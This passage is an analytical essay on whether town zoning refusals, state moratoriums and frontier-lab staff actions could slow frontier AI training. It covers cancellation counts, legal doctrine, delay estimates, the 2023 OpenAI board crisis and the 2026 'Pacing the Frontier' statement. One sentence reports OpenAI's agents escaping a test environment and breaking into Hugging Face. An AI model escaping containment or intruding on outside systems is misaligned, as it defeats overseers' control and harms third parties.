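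President Trump wants self-supply to become the rule. On October 21, 2026, he wrote on Truth Social that large new data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity*, 2026). He added that they should give or sell any surplus to the local community or the grid. Asianet Newsable's *Could Trump's Data Centre Plan Lower Electricity Bills?* points out that the post did not explain how the government would enforce this, and Free Press Journal's *Large Data Centers Should Pay Communities A Dividend* adds that it did not define what size of site counts as large. Trump meant to speed up construction, and in the same post he told companies to make deals with communities and get their projects built. But if an agency turned his words into a binding rule, developers that could have used the grid would have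 to join the queue for turbines.

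## Local permits and opposition to data centers

A developer that generates its own electricity can do without a grid connection, but it still needs permission to build. In the United States, towns, cities and counties make most land-use decisions, and in 2026 many of them rejected data centers.

### What local officials may refuse

Zoning rules divide a municipality into districts and list what people may build in each. Where the rules already allow data centers, a developer usually needs approval of its site plan, building permits, and water and sewer service. Otherwise, it must also ask officials to change the rules. In Prosper, Texas, White Rose Partners needed both a zoning change and an amendment to the town's land use plan for a $580 million data center. The planning commission voted 7–0 to recommend refusal, and the company withdrew hours before the town council was due to discuss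 the project, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a similar case in Wake County, North Carolina, where Natelli Investments applied for rezoning and annexation (bringing the land inside a town's boundary) to build a 250-megawatt campus. The company withdrew both applications after protests and a change in the zoning rules.

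Whether a court upholds a refusal depends partly on the kind of decision. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that a council changing its zoning rules acts as a legislature, and courts usually defer to it unless the decision was irrational, unconstitutional or improperly made. A board ruling on one developer's permit acts more like a court and needs evidence for its decision. A study showing that the cooling fans would exceed the town's noise limit might be enough, but speculation and unsupported complaints from neighbors would not.

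A town's power to restrain AI depends partly on whether a proposed data center needs rezoning or only a permit. A council worried about dangerous AI could probably decline to rezone a farm without proving anything about AI. If the land already had the right zoning, a board that refused a permit for the same reason would probably lose in court, because zoning codes set standards for things like noise and traffic but not for AI training.

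According to Legal 500, permanent bans are almost certain to fail in court because they shut out a lawful use of land. Many local governments therefore adopt a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving projects, while they write new rules. Courts tend to accept moratoriums of up to about 12 months but grow suspicious if they last longer or if officials never do the work they were meant to allow. Some moratoriums define data centers so broadly that they cover a local business's server room. Others may exceed a city's powers. In Eagan, Minnesota, a developer sued over a moratorium on large electrical service, arguing that only the state utility commission may regulate electricity demand.

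The article is partly a guide to arguments developers can use, and it says there is little case law on data centers so far. Its conclusions about bans may be too strong for states whose courts defer more to local voters.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, publishes widely quoted counts of data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the first-quarter total, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter total. The projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments that the group had begun tracking in that quarter. The group's lead analyst gave Fortune (2026) a total for 2025.

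Two other firms, Heatmap Pro and Relae, count cancellations. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) report Heatmap Pro's figures. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's count, in which local governments formally denied seven projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

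| Counted by | Period | Projects | Announced value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | At least 25 | – (4.7 gigawatts) | Canceled |
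| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | – | At least $260 billion | Canceled |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September 2026 | – | About $130 billion | Canceled |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |

Data Center Watch's total of $198 billion for the first half of 2026 includes both blocked and delayed projects, so a project delayed by six months counts as much as one that will never be built. It would therefore be unsafe to treat the whole amount as lost. Heatmap's total for cancellations alone in the same period is about $130 billion, but the two groups use different methods, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure delayed projects.

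The dollar values come from developers' announcements and can be too low or too high. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose the size of their investment. But some canceled projects may be duplicate applications, like those in the Texas grid queue, and canceling a duplicate does not reduce computing capacity. These figures are uncertain enough that Relae's value for the third quarter is half of Heatmap's.

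Few of the projects are known to be for frontier training. Companies also use data centers to store files, stream video and run existing AI models for customers, and developers often seek permits before naming a tenant. The totals are therefore a much better measure of opposition to data centers than of lost training capacity.

Opponents are now organized enough that towns' decisions are unlikely to be independent of one another. Rogelberg reports that Data Center Watch counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. The number then barely rose, to 843, but a single petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter. In some places residents organized in response to a rumor, before any developer had filed an application. As the example of the forty towns showed, a developer is much more likely to have nowhere to build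 if refusals tend to come together than if each town decides independently.

### Ballot measures and state moratoriums

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored restriction in 40 of them, according to National Law Review (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, while five other Ohio communities, including Urbana, approved outright bans (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Urbana was already defending a federal lawsuit that the developer Thor Equities had filed in June. A Wisconsin community now requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million.

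The 25-megawatt limit allows ordinary data centers but excludes the large campuses that hyperscalers build. Critics quoted by National Law Review say that the number has no clear technical basis and that officials will find it hard to measure. The limit still restricts frontier training, since the largest operating site uses nearly forty times as much power.

The tally of 40 out of 41 overstates how much land is closed to developers, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are already active, several of those in Illinois were only advisory, and the country has more than 19,000 municipal governments. The results do seem to match wider opinion, at least in Ohio, where 71 percent of respondents to an October poll by Bowling Green State University favored a temporary ban on new data centers. A proposal for a statewide vote there failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot but may return.

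A state can block data centers across a much larger area than a town can. On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order pausing new data centers for a year. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, describe it as the first state-level moratorium on building them. New York's legislature had passed its own one-year pause on permits for large data centers, but the governor had not signed it. Maine's lawmakers voted for a moratorium in April, but it failed when their governor did not sign it. By mid-July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills. Texas's governor later ordered a pause on grid connections, and then one on environmental permits.

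A governor can issue an executive order alone, which makes it easier to obtain than a law but also easier to withdraw. A governor who wants new industry may also let a pause expire. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who spoke to Long and Webb, said the industry worried less about New York than about the precedent. Developers now have to assume that any state might do the same.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data centers, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a federal pause in June. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, opposed the idea, saying it would "hand AI over to China". This is the asymmetry claim applied to data centers, and it is stronger against a national pause than against a town's refusal, because developers can still build elsewhere in the country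 if one town refuses.

### What opponents object to

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. In an August poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, whereas opinion had been roughly even a year earlier. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, only one in three people approved of the fast pace of data center construction overall, according to Gardner (2026), in *US energy chief exhorts data center backers to push back against opponents*. Someone who opposes a data center nearby may accept one in the next county. But if most people in every county oppose having one nearby, developers can run out of places to build even if few voters want a national ban.

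The stated objections are mostly local. Voters told reporters that they worry about water, electricity, noise and the loss of land. Denton, Texas, cited utility costs, environmental effects and grid reliability when it adopted a 90-day moratorium. The reasons people give vary somewhat by party. The lead analyst at Data Center Watch told Rogelberg that Democrats tend to object to environmental harm, while Republicans object to secrecy, falling property values, higher utility bills and the changing character of rural areas.

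Evidence supports some of these worries. According to CBS News, a Cornell University study in *Nature Energy* examined four large power grids between 2020 and 2025. It found that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices most where the grid was already strained, and that the cost fell hardest on poorer rural households.

Worry about AI itself also contributes to the opposition, but its effect is harder to measure. In CBS's exit poll at the November elections, most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters opposed a data center in their community. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. The two opinions are correlated, but one need not cause the other. Someone who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill may come to dislike AI as a result. Voters who expected more harm than good could also have had in mind lost jobs, invaded privacy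 and many other harms besides loss of control over AI systems. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who wants faster construction, listed job losses among the objections he was hearing. Sanders listed "existential threats" among his reasons for a moratorium, after the economy, privacy and children's mental health.

People may worry about AI more than the official reasons for denying a data center permit suggest. Officials who expect a lawsuit have good reason to cite water and noise, since courts accept those grounds. A resident who fears AI may likewise talk about traffic at a public hearing because the board can act on that.

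Opponents' mix of motives affects how easily a developer can change their minds. If residents object to higher bills, the developer can pay for the substation. Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents AI computing capacity to other companies, promised Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, in a letter that the company would pay for grid equipment and use sealed cooling systems that need little fresh water, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Makes Big Promise To Gina Hinojosa As Data Center Backlash Intensifies*. Such offers can overcome opposition at a higher cost to the developer, but they wouldn't satisfy a resident who doesn't want anyone to train the model.

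### Ways round a local refusal

Developers can respond quickly to a moratorium, as happened in Aurora, Colorado. On November 23, the city council voted unanimously to stop reviewing new data center applications across much of the city until September 30, 2027, or until it had adopted new rules. The same evening, the mayor announced that Vantage Data Centers had dropped a 500-megawatt project that would have been the largest announced in Colorado. Residents then learned that Microsoft had applied, hours before the pause took effect, to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet, according to OutFront Magazine (2026).

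A developer that missed the deadline could still apply to build on the undeveloped land in eastern Aurora, which the council deliberately left open. The council's decision serves its purpose of protecting homes from large industrial buildings, but it may do little to reduce the computing capacity that companies build in the area. Tara Miller, a resident who wants stricter oversight, complained that a "city by city, plot of land by plot of land" approach was not working.

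Projects further along may have vested rights, meaning a legal right to finish under the old rules. States differ on when these rights begin. In some, a developer who owns the land and holds a permit cannot claim compensation unless physical work has started. Politicians can also exempt projects that have already been approved. Hinojosa has said that Texas projects with permits could go ahead, and CoreWeave publicly welcomed this. Exempting such projects makes a moratorium easier to defend in court and delays its effect on computing capacity by a year or more.

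Developers have also begun suing. In early May, officials in Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium in areas outside its towns. RCM Hill, a company that held rights to buy 800 acres there, sued the county in federal court. It argued that Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them, which do not include stopping development. It also argued that the county owed it compensation because the moratorium had made its rights worthless. The county repealed the moratorium and instead required developers of large industrial projects to disclose details of their infrastructure, traffic and resource use.

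K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) interprets the repeal as apparent support for the company's view of the law. That may be too strong, because no court had ruled and a small county that can't afford to lose might give up a case it could win. The county also kept some leverage, since the new procedure can delay a project or make it more expensive.

A similar dispute in Saline, Michigan, involved a $16 billion data center that OpenAI and Oracle are to use. Local opponents won a vote against the project, but construction began within weeks, Fortune reports. The project's developer had sued the township for excluding a lawful use of land, and the township settled. Few local refusals have targeted a project so clearly linked to frontier AI, and the township could not enforce this one.

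Developers can also seek approval to build on federal land, where local zoning generally doesn't control what the government allows. In Boulder City, Nevada, the planning commission recommended in May that the city reject a data center on city land. The developer had also asked the Bureau of Land Management to let it replace a planned solar project nearby with a data center. The bureau agreed in June without a new environmental review, according to KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land*, an opinion piece that opposes the policy. An appeals board at the Interior Department halted the approval in September, and it was set aside for further review in October. In November, nearly 71 percent of the city's voters rejected data centers on a large area of city land, but the vote does not bind the bureau.

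Other federal sites may avoid this problem if they have room, power and fewer objectors. The Energy Department has selected four of its sites for possible private data centers. In southern Ohio, a SoftBank company plans to build on the site of the department's former uranium enrichment plant. But bills in Congress would ban data centers on federal land.

President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025 made federal land part of a wider policy. The order tells agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits, and to offer loans, grants and tax incentives. Qualifying projects include data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* (2025)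 notes that the order also covers high-voltage transmission lines. Faster federal permits help projects that are waiting for a federal agency, but a town that controls the zoning can still refuse to rezone a farm for a data center.

Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Usually, each data center trains its own copy of the model on a different portion of the data and regularly exchanges adjustments with the others so that the copies stay identical. Sending 1 terabyte of adjustments over a link of 10 terabits a second takes about 0.8 seconds. This method is practical between sites with very fast fiber connections, and Google trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers as early as 2023.

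A developer might build five 200-megawatt sites instead of a one-gigawatt campus. Losing one site would then remove a fifth of its capacity and, by the delay formula, set it back about three months. But five towns would have to agree, and each site would still be eight times the size allowed in the Ohio towns with a 25-megawatt limit. Staying below that limit would take more than forty sites. Splitting a training run across sites therefore reduces the power of any one town but gives little protection against widespread opposition.

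### Relocation or a national limit

In August 2026, CoreWeave CEO Intrator argued that opposition would affect where companies build but would not reduce demand, Fortune (2026) reports. At the time, 18 states had restricted data centers or were considering significant restrictions. After the November elections, he told CNBC that CoreWeave's building plans were "not being delayed or affected" and that work on its plan for 2028 was under way, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave CEO Cancels Stock-Sale Plan*.

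He had investors and customers to reassure, but he also knows his company's plans better than outsiders do. His statements are still consistent with a national limit, because demand can stay high while refusals reduce supply, and sites due to open by 2028 may already have their permits.

According to Heatmap, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, and roughly $1 trillion of planned investment faces sustained opposition. If these patterns continue, a developer that moves will often meet the same resistance at its next site. If a developer tried five sites, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success, all five would fail only about 3 percent of the time. The true risk is higher because organized opposition and state moratoriums can affect several sites at once.

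Construction data are mixed. Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* cites figures from the property firm CBRE showing that US capacity under construction fell from 6.35 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.99 a year later, the first fall since 2020. Developers faced delays over permits, zoning and power. But spending then rose sharply, reaching $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *August 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes, 2026). Construction costs have been rising by around a fifth each year, so higher prices explain part of the increase, but most of it must come from more building.

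Companies also leased a record 13.5 gigawatts of data center capacity in North America in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm DatacenterHawk in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Many of the leases cover buildings that don't yet exist, so the record shows that tenants expect developers to find sites, not that developers have found them. The worldwide vacancy rate fell from 3.5 to 1.8 percent in a year. Either strong demand or a shortage of permitted buildings would explain that fall.

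Direct measurements of relocation are scarce. The cancellation totals give little indication of whether the same company built the same capacity elsewhere. CBRE's data show development shifting toward Louisiana and Texas, where more land is available. Europe has seen a larger shift. The Nordic countries' share of European leasing rose from under 10 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025 and 49 percent in the first nine months of 2026, while the share of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin fell to 23 percent, according to the same DatacenterHawk research in TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) and InfoCom. Data centers can move across borders, but it is unknown how much of this movement came from refusals, since the Nordic countries also offer cheap power and a cold climate.

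Moving also takes time. Suppose that planned capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and that refusals force a share s of all new capacity to open elsewhere one year late. The delayed capacity is always at 40 percent of its planned level, because the plan grows by a factor of 2.5 during the year of delay. Total capacity is therefore below plan by a fraction 0.6s. If companies never replace the refused capacity, the shortfall approaches s over several years.

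A rough value for s comes from Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*, which puts planned investment at about $3 trillion for 3,146 US projects due to start between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap's $260 billion of cancellations is about 9 percent of that. If half of the $1 trillion now facing opposition were lost, the share would be about 17 percent. Treating every project that Data Center Watch counted in the second quarter as lost gives an upper estimate of about 50 percent of new large projects.

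| Share of new capacity refused | Delay if all of it opens elsewhere a year late | Delay if none of it is ever rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | 0.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 17 percent | 1.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 50 percent | 4.7 months | 9.1 months |

These shares are guesses with some support, because they combine figures from firms that define projects differently and because dollars are an imperfect guide to computing power. The 9 percent is nine months of cancellations divided by five years of planned starts, so it will rise if cancellations continue faster than developers propose new sites. Developers are still proposing many sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide above 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026.

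The calculation weakens the claim that relocation makes refusals harmless, because a one-year move causes more than half as much delay as permanent cancellation in every row of the table. Even so, under the first two estimates, the delay from refusals is smaller than the delay from late power and equipment, which is 2.6 to 4.7 months based on Sightline Climate's estimate. The two kinds of delay also overlap, because a project that has no transformer loses no time by waiting a few more months for a permit. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were under construction when Sightline made its estimate.

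Local opposition might hurt frontier developers less than the average company, because they can outbid other tenants for the data centers that do open. It might also hurt them more, because they want the largest sites, which attract the strongest opposition and exceed the new size limits. Most of the effect is still to come, since most of the sites that towns refused in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later.

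## Researchers and other staff

Towns and utilities mostly delay data centers that would open years from now, but staff could slow a model that is already in training, because the run needs people to watch it. Chips fail, and the model's error sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. Someone then has to decide whether to wait, restart from an earlier copy of the model, or change the settings.

Researchers can learn only part of this work from published papers. Companies keep their best methods secret, and experienced teams never write down much of what they know about why earlier runs went wrong. A new team with the same chips and code would probably repeat some expensive mistakes.

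### How scarce the staff are

Frontier developers are no longer small companies. In July 2026, Andrew Trask used LinkedIn profiles to count 10,473 people at OpenAI, 10,219 at Google DeepMind and 5,567 at Anthropic, as thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Many of them work in sales, operations or product engineering. Nobody publishes the number who could lead a frontier training run, but it is certainly far smaller.

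Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* values a good AI researcher at tens of millions of dollars and argues that a company would negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave. The figure is an advocate's estimate, but competitors' offers suggest it is not absurd. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A developer can also afford such sums. Fifty researchers at $20 million a year each would cost $1 billion, just over 1 percent of OpenAI's annual spending at its third-quarter rate.

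SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there two years later, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI. These figures imply that about 11 percent of Anthropic's recent hires and 18 percent of OpenAI's left each year. Both companies kept releasing better models, so a developer can lose many people and still improve its models if they leave gradually and it can hire others.

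Sudden departures are harder to absorb. The formula for suppliers also applies to staff. Suppose a training run needs ten specialist skills, two employees have each skill, and every employee is equally likely to leave. If 4 percent of the staff leave at once, the chance that the company loses both holders of at least one skill is 1 − (1 − 0.04²)¹⁰, or about 1.6 percent. If half leave, it is about 94 percent. Real departures would be less random, since teammates tend to share opinions and leave when their colleagues do. A small group that included most of one essential team could therefore do more damage than the example suggests.

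### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

Staff have come closest to using this power at OpenAI. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Brockman quit within hours (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*). Three senior researchers resigned the same night, including Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4. Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

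According to the timed headlines in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced by 12:17 a.m. California time on Monday that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft. By 6:49 a.m., OpenAI's staff were threatening in a letter to quit unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter, although he sat on the board and had helped to remove Altman.

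More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* reports that Brockman later said about 95 percent had signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

Fortune (2023) credited Altman's return to the threat of a brain drain and to Nadella, who had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. His guarantee made the threat believable, because employees could resign without losing their income. They also had money at stake in Altman's return. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed with the company.

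Judged by the five questions used earlier, the staff had a veto over OpenAI as a company. The board needed them and could not replace 700 people in time. The law let them resign, Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving, and no court would have ordered them back to work. But they had no veto over frontier development, because they were threatening to do the same work at Microsoft, which already ran OpenAI's computers and had rights to much of its technology. The move would have delayed their work by months, and then many of them would have been training models again.

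The crisis is therefore strong evidence that a nearly unanimous staff can overrule a board, but much weaker evidence that staff could stop AI development. The staff demanded the return of a chief executive who wanted to keep building, and his return served their financial interests. A demand to stop training would cost them money and would probably divide them. OpenAI has also grown almost fourteenfold since then, so 95 percent of its staff would now be nearly 10,000 people.

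### Letters and resignations

Google's staff had won a smaller victory in 2018. Google was helping the US military use AI to analyze drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees, or roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to end the work, and around a dozen resigned. Google then said it would not renew the contract. JS Tan, an organizer interviewed in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, says that public exposure forced the company to give in and that tech workers afterwards relied on open letters as their main tactic.

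The concession cost Google little, since press reports put the contract's initial value at around $9 million and the company's revenue was above $100 billion. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued working on the project, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Tan also says that managers who at first sympathized with their staff's activism later began to punish people for letters, walkouts and union drives.

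Individual safety researchers have tended to resign without making demands. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products," and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure soon afterwards. OpenAI dissolved Sutskever and Leike's team. Leike joined Anthropic, so his departure may have moved safety research from one frontier developer to another without slowing either.

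A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the "Right to Warn" letter, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. The letter asked companies to give up agreements that forbade criticism over risks. The signers also wanted protection from retaliation, the South China Morning Post reported. OpenAI had already stopped enforcing exit agreements under which former employees could lose their shares for criticizing the company. In 2025, California passed a law protecting some whistleblowers at frontier developers, but neither change gave staff any say over training.

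Employees of competing companies began to act together in 2026. Hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed a letter about military uses of AI after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories argued that officials were using each company's fear that the others would give in, and that this would fail if staff knew everyone's position. OpenAI nevertheless signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

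OpenAI's staff had more success in challenging the company's political ties. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees pressed the company in May to clarify its links with the group, and that the company publicly distanced itself on June 1. The article casts doubt on how much changed, because one of the super PAC's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder." Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026) uses internal messages to describe the dispute. Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026) reports that seven employees have since given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super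 PAC that supports candidates who favor tighter safety rules and was set up partly to oppose Leading the Future.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes staff at several companies urging executives to pause development. Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its competitors, and four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. OpenAI's agents had already alarmed executives in July by escaping from a test environment and breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, so Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of these statements more than their content.

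| Case | Demand | Share of staff | Labor withheld | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End work on drone footage | About 5 percent of Google | Around a dozen resigned | Google did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI crisis, 2023 | Restore Altman and replace the board | About 95 percent | Threatened, not carried out | Altman back and most of the board replaced within five days |
| OpenAI safety resignations, 2024 | No formal demand | A handful | Yes, by those who left | OpenAI dissolved the safety team |
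| "Right to Warn," 2024 | Freedom to criticize companies over risks | 13 people, some of them former staff | No | Some legal protection in California |
| Letter on military uses, 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Hundreds at Google and OpenAI | No | OpenAI signed its own agreement |
| OpenAI and the super PAC, 2026 | Clarify the company's links | Unknown | No | A public statement |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Act responsibly and stop racing | One person | Yes | Chief executives endorsed a slower pace, on condition that others joined |

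In most of these cases, staff got concessions when an executive could grant them without giving up much. None of the letters included a request that a company stop training a model. The table also has no example of a frontier developer's staff striking over safety, so nobody knows how a company would respond to such a strike.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, is the largest statement by frontier staff. It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, but they make no requests of their employers and do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

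akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made that day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Trask's slightly later count came to 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company.

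If every signatory at OpenAI had resigned, the company would have lost about as many people as it normally loses in two months, assuming SignalFire's turnover rate applied to the whole staff. Anthropic would have lost about as many as it normally loses in eleven months. But the signatories included people who would be unusually hard to replace. One of them, Nicholas Joseph, leads Anthropic's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. At least five OpenAI signatories had pretraining in their job titles.

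Their managers signed too, so the statement is a poor example of workers confronting an employer. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, as did Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. thezvi noticed that xAI's staff were conspicuously absent.

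### Why the signatories did not threaten to stop work

Many signatories accept the asymmetry claim. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote beside his signature, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that no participant is willing to stop alone. On this view, a strike at one company would mostly help its competitors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that laboratories want a neutral, government-backed party that could check whether everyone had slowed down.

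Others saw no reason to slow down yet. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not dangerous but that the option to slow down might become necessary. Danny Sawyer of Google wanted governments to plan any slowdown in advance, because he thought one improvised during a crisis could do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not be excessive. By contrast, Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development. These people could agree on preparing for a slowdown, but a threat to stop work would have divided them.

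Several also hoped that signing would change what their colleagues and competitors believed. Jeff Klingner of Google argued that coordination becomes possible once people at every laboratory, and in China and the United States, see that the others want to slow down too. This fits Grace's game, in which each player prefers to do what the other does. A public list of names reduces the fear of being the only one to hold back, though it does not bind the people who sign it.

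The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes one critic, the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Others suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories' employers "could just stop."

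Sinofsky is right about what staff could do, and the signatories are partly right about what it would achieve. If staff at one laboratory stopped work, they would delay frontier development only by that laboratory's lead over the next. If staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, the delay would be those companies' lead over Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, which might be several months. Some signatories would consider that valuable. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, thought that coordination between the American companies was feasible and might even be straightforward, and that the race with China was the greater danger. If he is right, staff could ask their employers for a conditional agreement without waiting for the US government.

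Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the statement was too timid. He objected to vague phrases such as "emerging risks" and wanted the signatories to say that society may need to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed about the danger but thought that many of them would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. They disagreed about whether to use the names to show legislators that concern is widespread, which a weaker text does, or to show how many people were ready to act, which would have required a stronger one.

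A reader of thezvi's post contrasted the statement with the 2023 OpenAI letter, which worked because staff addressed it to their own board. Threatening to leave OpenAI gives the company a reason to negotiate but puts little direct pressure on the US government. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such statements make it politically safer for policymakers to act. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The statement did not persuade him, but some members of Congress were more receptive to the staff's warnings.

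### Attempts to organize

Some employees now want to build an organization that could make demands of their companies. In September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Unions already exist elsewhere in the industry. A photograph in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) shows members of the Alphabet Workers Union protesting in New York in 2023 against layoffs at Google. About 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were reportedly seeking a union in 2025 because they objected to military contracts.

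American law would give such an organization some protection. Astral Codex Ten explains that two employees acting together are enough for "concerted activity," and that a company may not fire them for organizing or for striking over working conditions. The post argues that many safety questions count as working conditions, including the staffing of safety teams and the automation of researchers' own jobs. Employees who strike purely to prevent a catastrophe could lose their protection. The post describes this as a minor problem, because firing dozens of top researchers would hurt the company more than negotiating with them.

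The federal law that argument relies on doesn't protect supervisors, and many of the people best placed to stop a training run manage others. A junior engineer may therefore have a right to strike over safety staffing when the head of pretraining does not. Without that protection, senior staff would have to rely on being hard to replace.

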